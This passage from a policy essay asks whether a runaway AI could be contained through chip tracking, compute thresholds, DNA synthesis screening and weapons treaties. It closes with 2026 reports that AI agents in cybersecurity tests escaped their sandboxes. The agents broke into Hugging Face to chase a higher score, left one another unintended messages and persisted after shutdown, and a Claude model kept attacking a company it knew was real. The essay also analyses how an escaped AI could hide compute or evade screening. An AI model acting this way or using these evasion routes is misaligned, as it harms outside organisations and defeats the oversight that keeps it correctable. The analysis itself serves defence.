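The United States has begun to build parts of this system, mainly to keep advanced chips from China. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips and make exporters report evidence of smuggling. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill, stresses that the bill does not require a "kill switch" or any mechanism that stops a chip from working outside an approved area. The authorities would learn that a chip had moved, but whoever had it could keep using it.

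Nvidia has resisted endorsing the bill. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says the company fears that foreign customers will stop trusting its chips, whose security Chinese authorities have already questioned. In March 2026 an industry association that includes Nvidia called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet such requirements.

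The technical objection became harder to maintain in the following weeks. On 30 November Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its AI chips must use its location tool (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool already monitored more than 100,000 chips. This is a useful trial, but a smuggler could still look for a seller whose chips the tool does not cover.

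The US Commerce Department had also issued rules in November against using chips in other countries to get around export limits. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. These rules target remote use, which location checks cannot address because a user can be thousands of kilometres from the chip. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records that at the hearing on 3 December, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, described reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Southeast Asia.

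The same day, Scott endorsed a group of chip bills for the annual defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). In early December, Congress had not yet passed the Chip Security Act, one of three chip-security bills under consideration for that package.

None of these measures limits what an American company may train, but they could help a later agreement, because inspectors would already have working location checks and records of where many chips went. Researchers have made less progress on the harder task of showing what a chip is doing without revealing its owner's secrets. Scher and colleagues still rely on inspectors at the site for that.

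### A finished model needs far fewer chips

Training is the easiest time to catch a dangerous AI, because running a finished model takes much less hardware. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, as in the example of the slow line. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold the weights, and 16 would leave 280 gigabytes free for running the model.

The proposed agreement would allow up to 16 chips outside monitored facilities, which is enough to run one copy of a very large, one-terabyte model on a legal, unmonitored machine. A smaller model would need even fewer chips. Once training ends, the 10,000 chips that trained the terabyte model could run 625 copies of it.

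Given these numbers, an escaped AI could probably find a computer to run on. It might not need its own machine, since it could rent chips that other people use for ordinary business. The chips would be in the correct location and their power use would look normal, so inspectors would have to know which model was running. Checking customers' identities would help, but an AI could persuade or pay someone to rent the chips for it.

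Scher and colleagues accept that supervising inference would require more invasive measures than supervising training. Their proposed agreement focuses on training because they want to stop before anyone has trained an AI that can cause a catastrophe merely by running. If governments wait until such an AI exists, they will have to control both training and inference.

Supervising training could still help after an AI escapes. To train a much more capable successor, the AI would need far more chips than it needs to run itself, and the attempt might reveal it. One copy on 16 chips also works much more slowly than thousands of copies in a data centre. But the AI might improve without a large training run, for example by writing better tools for itself, and even one copy could do harm if it was clever enough.

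Freely available weights create a similar problem even if no AI escapes. If the best models with downloadable weights are three months behind the best closed ones, governments have about three months after a dangerous closed model is released before anyone can download its equal. After that, they can forbid people to use it, but they cannot recall the copies.

### How quickly a threshold wears out

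Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a fixed threshold would allow better models every year. The table shows how long 16 unmonitored chips would take to train a model that initially needs 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

| Years after the agreement begins | Training time on 16 chips |
|---|---|
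| 0 | 5 years |
| 1 | 20 months |
| 2 | 6.6 months |
| 3 | 67 days |
| 4 | 22 days |

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, on its own cut the computing needed to about a seventh, according to another estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. Inspectors could prepare for a steady threefold decline, but a jump like that might come without warning.

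These gains come from better data as well as better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined model designs and training text from different years between 2019 and 2025. At a budget of 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, better data multiplied efficiency by 12 and better models by 3.7. If a research ban had stopped all work on models but not on data, efficiency would still have grown by about 50% a year. A ban would therefore also have to cover people who collect and filter text, whose work can look much like that of any company with a large website.

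The experiment used 100,000 times less computing than the proposed ban allows, and larger runs may benefit differently. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements do little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his invented example, one method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP and four times as efficient at 10<sup>25</sup>. This helps the agreement, because people who obeyed the cap would gain less from such methods and might not discover them. The threefold estimate may therefore be too pessimistic if nobody can do large runs.

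### OpenAI's sudden improvement

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) gives OpenAI's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. A model with a lower loss has usually learned more.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a post for the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the pretraining loss figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February, or 7.1 times as fast. By this fit, the loss improved more in the nine months to November than in the previous three years.

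The graph plots loss against each model's release date, so it cannot show whether OpenAI lowered the loss by using more chips or by using its chips more efficiently. A threshold would catch only the first, so the graph does not show that thresholds now lose their effectiveness seven times as fast.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on LessWrong, offers a fairly ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then it solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and used the computing power it had built up in the meantime. If so, the steep line partly shows delayed progress arriving at once. Averaged over the whole four years, the loss fell by about 0.047 a year, roughly twice the earlier rate. That is still faster, but much less alarming than a factor of seven.

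Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out two problems with the measurements: OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces during this period, which may have affected the scores, and it tested the models on a small amount of text. He still doubts that the jump is an illusion. He also quotes a METR staff member who attributes much of the recent acceleration in AI research to efficiency. The evidence suggests that a threshold set in 2025 is out of date, but it is too weak to show how soon the next one would be.

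A limit on loss would avoid part of this problem. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes Pachocki's proposal to use loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Each company would stop at an agreed level of loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Companies could not get around the limit with a more efficient method, because the limit applies to the result of pretraining, not the computing used.

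But pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and learn from their successes. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Companies that had reached the limit could put more effort into reinforcement learning, or use the wait to find better training methods. Inspectors could measure loss only in models they knew about, so the limit would not help them find a secret project. A threshold on total computing covers both stages of training, which is a reason to keep it even if companies also adopt limits on loss.

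### Smuggled chips and scattered sites

Efficiency matters most to people who already have unmonitored chips, and many do. CSET calls it "indisputable" that chips are reaching unauthorised countries, including China, although nobody knows how many. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary supporting the Chip Security Act, refers to $2.5 billion in sales of smuggled chips. At Scher and colleagues' price for H100s, that would buy about 80,000, or fewer if the smugglers charged extra. Eighty thousand H100s could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in under nine hours. CSIS reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to get more than two million chips from TSMC.

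These smuggling cases show that having few manufacturers is not enough to keep track of chips, since even a company that makes nearly all the advanced ones may not know who ends up with them. The smugglers evaded export controls that mostly relied on paperwork, so the cases do not establish whether they could also evade location checks and inspections. Chips also last for years, so inspectors under an agreement that begins in 2028 would have to find those that disappeared in 2026.

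A project could also divide its chips among many sites. Nineteen groups of 16 chips, each within the limit, could together perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 100 days. The main obstacle is communication, because chips training one model must repeatedly combine their updates to it. Sending a terabyte of updates over a connection of one gigabit per second takes more than two hours, whereas chips in one building have far faster links. Training methods that combine updates less often reduce this delay, so inspectors should not count on slow connections to keep large runs in one place.

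If scattering the chips halved their efficiency, the same run would take 37 sites instead of 19. More sites would mean more purchases, more staff and regular traffic between sites, any of which might attract attention. Scattered training would therefore evade a rule that counts chips at each site more easily than it would evade investigators who also track spending and staff. A sensible rule would count all the chips one organisation controls, though a secret project would try to hide who controls them.

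### Lower thresholds and limits on research

Members could respond to better methods by lowering the thresholds, which Scher and colleagues would allow after the agreement takes effect. To keep pace with a threefold gain each year, the ban would have to fall from 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to about 10<sup>22</sup> in four years. The limit of 16 chips would have to fall to a single chip in about two and a half years. After that, inspectors would have to deal with ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

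This is why they regard limits on research as essential. If a ban slowed efficiency gains from a factor of 3 a year to a factor of 1.2, the limit would take about 15 years to fall from 16 chips to one. That would be long enough to matter to people who hope to use the time to make AI safe, but shorter than the several decades that Yudkowsky and Soares want. Such a ban would also require controls on ideas, which are the part of the plan hardest to reconcile with liberty.

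The low threshold gives governments some extra time. If the smallest dangerous training run today takes 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a ban at 10<sup>24</sup> leaves a thousandfold margin, which gains of threefold a year would use up in a little over six years. If it takes only 10<sup>25</sup>, the margin would last about two years. Nobody knows which figure is closer, so governments can't tell how much time they have.

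Scher and colleagues believed in late 2025 that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that progress in AI could make it less effective. Their assumption that few people can do the forbidden research may be the first to fail. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of better training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. If a model that can do such research becomes available for download, interviewing ten thousand researchers will no longer be enough, because the model could do the same work on 16 chips that nobody is required to declare.

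## Whether chemistry and biology laboratories can be supervised

If an AI escapes its box and the controls on computers fail, supervising chemistry and biology laboratories might still limit the damage it can do. Supervisors can check a laboratory's owners, suppliers and delivery addresses.

### Molecules by mail order

Laboratories entered the argument largely through a scenario that Yudkowsky published in 2008, in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. A very fast AI with only an internet connection sets out to get advanced nanotechnology, which would build objects and machines with control over individual atoms. In outline, the AI takes four steps:

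| Step | Whose help the AI needs |
|---|---|
| Design proteins that would assemble into a very simple machine | Nobody's, if it can do this without experiments |
| Order the molecules online | The companies that make and deliver them |
| Get someone to combine the deliveries | One person whom it has paid, threatened or fooled |
| Use the simple machine to build better ones | Nobody's, if the first machine works |

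Yudkowsky guessed that these steps might take about a week. An AI that thinks a million times faster than a human would do about 19,000 years of human thinking in that time, and he expected it to find a better plan than his. An objection to one of his steps therefore rules out only that route. But because any objection can be answered by supposing a better plan, his argument gives little evidence that a workable route exists.

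The week in his scenario begins once the AI can work out how proteins fold. In 2020 AlphaFold, an AI system from the company DeepMind, learned to predict the shapes of most proteins from their sequences, and no nanotechnology followed. This suggests that folding was never the only obstacle, although AlphaFold is nowhere near a superintelligence and so did not test the scenario. A designer must also know what a protein will do among thousands of other molecules, which people still learn mainly by experiment.

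If the AI also needs experiments, they become a bottleneck, and a week is far too short. Luuk contrasts a takeover that depends on a new physical invention with a "disaster waiting to happen", in which something capable of causing a catastrophe already exists and only a narrow set of permissions protects it. A laboratory that already holds a dangerous virus is closer to the second case. The time experiments take therefore offers more protection against weapons that have yet to be invented than against existing ones.

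Supervisors can intervene at the second and third steps. Given the experiments on persuasion, they have reason not to rely on everyone refusing to help. Companies are a better checkpoint because they can apply the same checks to every order. Governments have done the most to promote such checks among DNA suppliers.

### Screening orders for DNA

A customer who wants a piece of DNA sends the supplier its sequence of nucleotides, the molecule's building blocks. In synthesis screening, software compares this sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and the supplier checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to order it. Both checks are necessary because a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus.

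*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) traces the American rules to episodes such as one in 2006, when a supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without adequately vetting the buyer. The larger suppliers agreed on common checks, but for decades these were mostly voluntary.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy, which will apply in full from October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, verify their customers, report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and keep records for at least eight years. NIST, the standards agency, will write the standards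 and test the screening tools by trying to get past them. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA in the customer's own laboratory and would let an AI's helper bypass the supplier. New machines must therefore run only jobs that an approved screener has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

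The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens gets no federal money. That figure understates how much the gap matters for containment, because a person acting for an AI need not be a researcher. Suppliers that sell to both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone, but those that sell only to private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

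*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, quotes three American experts who accept the need for screening but see further gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that customers could split their purchases among several suppliers, none of which would see the whole order. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back the many already in use but does not require it. She adds that people can alter existing DNA without ordering any. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls compulsory verification real progress but doubts that NIST will get enough money to do its part in time.

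Other countries are mostly further behind. Mehta and Hopkins found only voluntary guidance in Britain and no national policy in China or India. The European Union is considering a law that would make screening compulsory, with fines of up to 5% of a company's global revenue, but does not expect to adopt it before 2027. Mehta and Hopkins argue that a rule for the whole American market might cover about half of all orders worldwide, because American customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA and foreign suppliers that wanted their business would have to comply.

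Screening half of all orders would stop many careless criminals, but a determined customer could buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the rest may screen without advertising it, and many are probably small. But an AI would need to find only one supplier that doesn't screen, however much of the market does.

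*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030, which are that more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers and that 90% recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose exactly 80% of suppliers screen, and 90% of those catch a given dangerous order. A customer who picks a supplier at random then has a 28% chance of getting the order through, and a customer who knows which suppliers don't screen is certain to succeed.

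For this reason, Monrad and colleagues also want policies and public statements to leave a bad actor unsure which suppliers might let an order through. Certification works against this aim because researchers with federal grants must be able to find out which suppliers are certified, and anyone who can see that information can also tell which are not. The problem would be completely solved only if every supplier screened orders.

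Many in the field want a law that requires this. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), which researchers, national security experts and former White House officials signed in June, calls for compulsory screening and record-keeping. Major American suppliers also support legislation, since they now compete with firms that save money by skipping the checks. Members of both parties have introduced bills in both houses of Congress, and NTI hopes the next Congress will combine and pass them early in 2027.

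### Tests with proteins that AI has redesigned

Most screening software looks for sequences that resemble known threats. AI design tools can change a harmful protein's sequence while trying to preserve its shape and function, so the software might not detect the new version.

In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested whether four screening tools would flag AI-redesigned versions of 72 harmful proteins. They generated about 76,000 designs but did not make any of the proteins. The tools had flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones. One tool flagged only about 23% of the redesigned ones, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. After the developers repaired their software, the average detection rate rose to 72%, and it was 97% for the designs most likely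 to still work, according to computer analysis.

If the computer analysis is right, the higher figure is more relevant, because a harmful protein that has stopped working poses little threat. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, tested this kind of prediction in a laboratory, using harmless proteins as stand-ins. They concluded that the design tools of the time could not reliably rewrite a protein to escape screening while keeping its activity.

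A customer might also order a gene in pieces. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, July 2026) reports how the repaired tools performed on about 700,000 fragments of redesigned proteins. Two of the four tools still worked well on fragments as short as 50 nucleotides. Of the other two, one missed too many harmful fragments and one raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better.

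Their measure, Matthews correlation coefficient, counts both kinds of error. If TP and TN are the numbers of harmful and harmless sequences that a tool labels correctly, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses, then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

A perfect tool scores 1, and guessing scores about 0. A tool that correctly labels 90 of 100 harmful sequences and 90 of 100 harmless ones scores 0.8, and one that correctly labels 75 of each scores 0.5. The four tools scored between about 0.5 and 0.8 on 50-nucleotide pieces, so a supplier's choice of software still makes a considerable difference.

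The retest was also easier than it may appear, because Wittmann, Wheeler and their co-authors used only designs that at least three of the four tools had flagged when whole. The results show that cutting up a detectable design does little to hide it, but not how well the tools would detect fragments of designs that most of them had missed whole.

Screening by resemblance will probably get weaker as design tools improve. Wittmann and colleagues warn that existing screening software would be useless against a working protein that hardly resembled any natural one, although current design tools seem largely unable to make such proteins. The obvious replacement is software that predicts what a sequence does. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues that this is feasible, because physics and chemistry allow only a small part of all possible sequences to work as proteins, and a model could learn what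 those have in common. It proposes starting with toxins, whose effects are simpler than those of a whole virus. As of July, nobody had a version ready for suppliers.

A superintelligence might well design something that neither kind of software recognised. A cautious supplier could still refuse any sequence it did not understand, just as a guard can refuse any program that nobody has proved safe. But much legitimate research involves new sequences, so that rule would turn away many honest customers. Checking the customer is cheaper and works just as well when nobody understands the order, but it fails if the AI has recruited someone with a real laboratory and a good reputation.

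These defences have rarely been tested against real attackers. James Diggans of the supplier Twist Bioscience said that "close to zero" people had tried to produce malicious proteins, as Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reported. That record covers human customers and may not predict what an AI that wanted to do harm would try. The 97% figure also comes from a test in which nobody adapted their methods to the repaired tools.

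However, the 97% that were flagged may matter more than the 3% that got through. If an AI's helper placed 100 such orders, the suppliers would flag about 97 of them, and under the new policy investigators would hear about it. An AI that could not test its designs against the screening software in advance would therefore run a large risk of detection with every order.

### The chemical and biological weapons conventions

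Screening controls customers, but governments also have laboratories, and two treaties are supposed to stop them from making weapons there.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, member states declare the plants that make or use listed chemicals, and an international organisation in The Hague sends inspectors to check. A member can also demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, but none did so in the first 25 years. In 2023 the inspectors confirmed that the members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared.

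A determined member can violate the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over its declared weapons, but the inspectors' organisation later found that its air force had carried out further chemical attacks. The inspections are also suited to military-scale weapons programmes. For example, a plant that makes the most widely traded of the listed chemicals has to declare them only if it produces more than 30 tonnes a year. Someone working for an AI would probably want far less, since they would have no army to supply.

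The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. Countries spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. Inspecting for biological weapons is harder than inspecting for chemical ones because a small laboratory can be enough to make them, and equipment that grows microbes for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. Article IV obliges members to take "any necessary measures" against biological weapons on their own territory. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* suggests that this may require them to screen DNA orders, now that free automated screening exists. If governments accepted that reading, they would have a legal basis for universal screening without negotiating a new treaty.

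The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign scientists argued for years about whether to believe them. The outside world learned how big the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

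The programme employed tens of thousands of people. If it had an average of 20,000 staff over 15 years, they worked 300,000 person-years before a senior insider revealed it to the West. The earlier example of a secret computing project assumed that each worker had a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, or one report for every 50 person-years. On these figures, Soviet insiders were about 6,000 times less likely to report their programme. Many of them did not know the real purpose of their work, and those who did lived in a police state that they could not easily leave.

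An AI without a government behind it could not close a city to foreigners or threaten its helpers' families with prison. But it might need only a few helpers, and even they might not know what they were helping to make. The Soviet case is therefore strong evidence of what a state could hide, on an AI's behalf or for its own AI project, but weaker evidence of what a fugitive AI could hide.

### What AI can do in a laboratory now

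In November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, that its general-purpose models could design new proteins, a job that had usually required specialised models. In laboratory tests, proteins based on the designs showed signs of binding (sticking) to each of five target molecules. Specialised models helped by supplying sequences and choosing candidates. UA.News reported, in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*, that about 11% of the designs bound to their targets.

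An 11% success rate is useful to a drug company, which can test a hundred designs and keep the eleven that work, but it is far too low for someone who has to get everything right in a single delivery. If a simple machine needs ten different proteins, and each design has an independent 11% chance of working, the chance that all ten work is 0.11<sup>10</sup>, or about one in four billion.

Ordering spares would solve part of this problem. With 46 versions of each protein, there is a 95% chance that at least one version of every protein works. But the order grows from ten designs to 460, and someone has to test them all to find the right ones. That would take a laboratory with trained staff, which is much easier to notice than the single accomplice in Yudkowsky's scenario. It is also easier to design a protein that binds than one that works as part of a machine. The calculation doesn't apply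 to a superintelligence that could get nearly every design right, but the scenario depends heavily on that ability. Even with a 90% success rate per protein, all ten would work only about 35% of the time.

What an AI can do through a human accomplice is also limited by that person's laboratory skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. Laboratory work depends on habits and physical skills that are hard to learn from even good written advice.

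A trial of this size can miss a considerable effect, though. Suppose 5% of novices would finish such a set of tasks without AI and 10% would finish with it. With 153 people split evenly between the two groups, the trial would have only about a one in five chance of finding a significant difference. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and their successors are much more capable. The novices did the tasks themselves, whereas an AI with money could hire an experienced technician or pay a company to run the experiments.

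Automated laboratories could remove the need for skilled technicians, because customers send instructions as software and robots do the mixing, heating and measuring. In 2023 a team at Carnegie Mellon University connected GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, to laboratory robots and had it plan and run some well-known chemical reactions, though people still had to carry the samples between machines. Mehta and Hopkins list the rise of automated laboratories and AI agents among the factors that increase the danger from AI in biology.

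These laboratories would make two of Yudkowsky's four steps easier, because an AI could order an experiment as it would order a molecule, without finding someone to carry it out. They would also make failed designs less of an obstacle, since an AI could test 460 proteins, learn from the results and try again, though it would still have to wait for each test.

A robot, however, is in some ways easier to supervise than a technician. It can record every step it takes, it does only what its software allows, and nobody can bribe it. The American policy already requires new benchtop synthesisers to block unauthorised jobs, and governments could apply the same rule to robots that handle dangerous materials. The rule would be only as reliable as the software that enforces it, and an AI good at breaking into computers would attack that software first. A physical key, which Luuk recommends for the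 most dangerous digital commands, would be harder to bypass remotely.

### The dispute over nanotechnology

All of these controls deal with existing chemistry and biology, but Yudkowsky's fourth step leads to a technology that does not exist, and people disagree about whether it ever will.

*Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a Foresight Institute paper by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, divides nanotechnology into four levels. The first includes biotechnology and ordinary chemical synthesis, and the fourth is atomically precise manufacturing, which would make products in large quantities with every atom in its intended place. They see the serious danger in the fourth level, mainly from deliberate abuse, and wrote that it was still decades away. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI goes from the first level to the fourth in about a week.

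Umbrello and Baum (2018) note in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* that atomically precise manufacturing does not exist and may not be feasible, though they think its effects could be dramatic if it is feasible.

The best-known argument against it came from Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who debated Drexler in 2003. Smalley argued that a machine could not place atoms one at a time because its "fingers", being made of atoms themselves, would be too thick for the work and would stick to whatever they held. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers, and that the machinery in living cells already builds complex molecules to exact plans. Smalley answered that this machinery depends on water, which greatly limits what it can make.

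Cells prove that molecular machines are possible, but not that such machines could build a computer chip or a weapon out of hard, dry materials. The dangerous version of nanotechnology depends on machines that can. A superintelligence might find a way to make them, but only if chemistry allows it.

Peterson and her co-authors argue that if nanotechnology weapons are possible, present methods of monitoring weapons would not detect their development. Nuclear programmes need large installations, some of which are visible to satellites. A programme to build weapons from molecules might fit into a small laboratory with a few staff and general-purpose equipment. Supervisors would have to monitor what such laboratories do at the molecular level to find it. Stopping all biological weapons would require about as much monitoring, so they think a world safe from attack by nanotechnology would already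 be safe from attack by biotechnology. They cite the illegal drug trade as evidence that today's surveillance cannot stop even a very large illegal business.

Human inspectors with enough access to supervise chemistry and biology laboratories would have the power of a police state. Peterson and colleagues prefer a decentralised network of automatic monitors that reveal nothing unless they detect a warning sign from a list agreed in advance. If the monitors checked a million laboratory procedures a day and one in 100,000 set off a false alarm, people would look at about ten innocent procedures a day and never see the other 999,990.

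This comes close to the surveillance with guarantees that Nielsen hoped for, and it has a rough precedent. ThinThread, an early project at the US National Security Agency, encrypted the data it collected about individuals, to be unlocked only if a judge found probable cause. The technology may have worked, but the agency cancelled the project shortly before the attacks of September 2001 and later adopted a similar system without those protections.

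The network would also need a list of warning signs that covered the danger. It is reasonable to expect such a list for known pathogens, but it would be very difficult to write one for machines that nobody has yet invented. Peterson and her co-authors suggest that people will probably be able to simulate advanced nanotechnology well before they can build it, and could design defences in the interval. They describe an "active shield", Drexler's name for a network of devices that would detect and physically respond to an attack. Its designs would be public, and every country would switch it on at the same time, so that nobody had to trust a single operator.

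Peterson and her co-authors doubt that this would go according to plan. Countries that had designed the shield in such detail would also be close to building the weapons, and the first to be ready could attack before the others had any protection. Even a country that wanted peace might strike first out of fear that another was about to. They see no simple answer to this problem, and a superintelligence helping one of those countries with its designs could make the fear worse.

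## Whether an escape would be noticed and reversed

People who supervise messages, computers and laboratories will all miss something, but containment might still be enough if they notice a breach early and undo it before it does lasting harm. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each reported that AI agents had acted against real organisations during tests. These reports provide some evidence of how long people take to notice.

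### Why delay matters

An escaped AI may copy itself, and each copy is another chance for the defenders to fail. Suppose they have a 99% chance of finding and removing any given copy. If there are ten copies, they have a 90% chance of removing them all. With 100 copies the chance is 37%, and with 1,000 it is about one in 23,000. If the number of copies doubles every day, the AI goes from one copy to ten in a little over three days and to 1,000 in about ten days. A week's delay could therefore reduce the defenders' chance of removing every copy from 90% to almost zero.

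The defenders don't have to find every copy at the first attempt. As with an infectious disease, the outcome depends on how many new copies each copy makes, on average, before somebody removes it. If the average is one half, 1,000 copies produce about 500 more, then 250, and the outbreak dies out. If the average is two, the number of copies grows until the AI runs out of computers it can use. The comparison works less well for a copy that makes no others and waits. Running a finished model takes few chips, so such a copy could sit on one rented machine for a long time.

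An AI can also do harm outside its containment while it is still running on its developer's computers. This is much easier to reverse, because the developer can switch the AI off. In the incidents of 2026, the AIs acted on outside systems while running in tests that their developers or testers controlled.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. One was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was a research model the company never meant to release. The test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

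From 8 July, agents running on these models got around the controls and reached the internet while trying to get a better score. According to OpenAI, they guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might hold the answers to the test, and they broke into part of its systems between 11 and 13 July. They gained administrator-level access less than 13 hours after first getting in. This resembles a 2016 example from Babcock and colleagues, in which an AI that seeks only a high score ends up outside its test.

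The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They also took passwords and other credentials, downloaded four private collections of code and copied some private data. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. In its first statement, *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with the models and data it offers to the public.

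Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It investigated largely with its own AI and could tell that an autonomous AI system was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July there was an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's network, and the next day the two companies found that they had been looking at the same stolen credentials. This was nine days after the break-in began and twelve days after the agents first reached the internet.

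OpenAI had had earlier chances to stop them, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. OpenAI's technical report traces the signs back to May:

- In May, agents in separate training runs began leaving one another messages, which nobody had intended. By 26 May some had reached the internet. At around that time, an internal team saw examples of both.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the cybersecurity test and advised that there was no need to stop the run.
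- On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Investigators found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it, so OpenAI took it offline and fixed the weaknesses it knew about.
- On 7 July the tests resumed. The next day, agents were on the internet again through a weakness that nobody had known about.

The monitoring worked better than the response to it. In the calculation for repeated escape attempts, the keepers did well only if they shut the AI down permanently after catching it. But OpenAI restarted its tests within two days. The people in charge of incident response did not yet know that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered.

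The clean-up shows that reversing an escape can take a lot of work, even on a company's own computers. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. They then rebuilt the affected systems. OpenAI believed it had shut down every version of the research model by 23 July, but found one more on 29 July.

Another, more worrying discovery suggests that switching off an AI may not be enough to reverse its escape. On 19 July a different OpenAI model, in a separate test, came across material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping those agents had not removed the material. Takashita's warning about notes that an AI leaves for its later sessions also applies when a different model finds them.

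### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own tests. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and searched the records of 141,006 runs. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which a Claude model had gained access to a real organisation's systems.

In each case the model was taking part in an exercise in which it had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a piece of secret information. Its instructions said that it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the exercises, it did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives these accounts of what followed:

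- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It recognised that the company was real and continued anyway.
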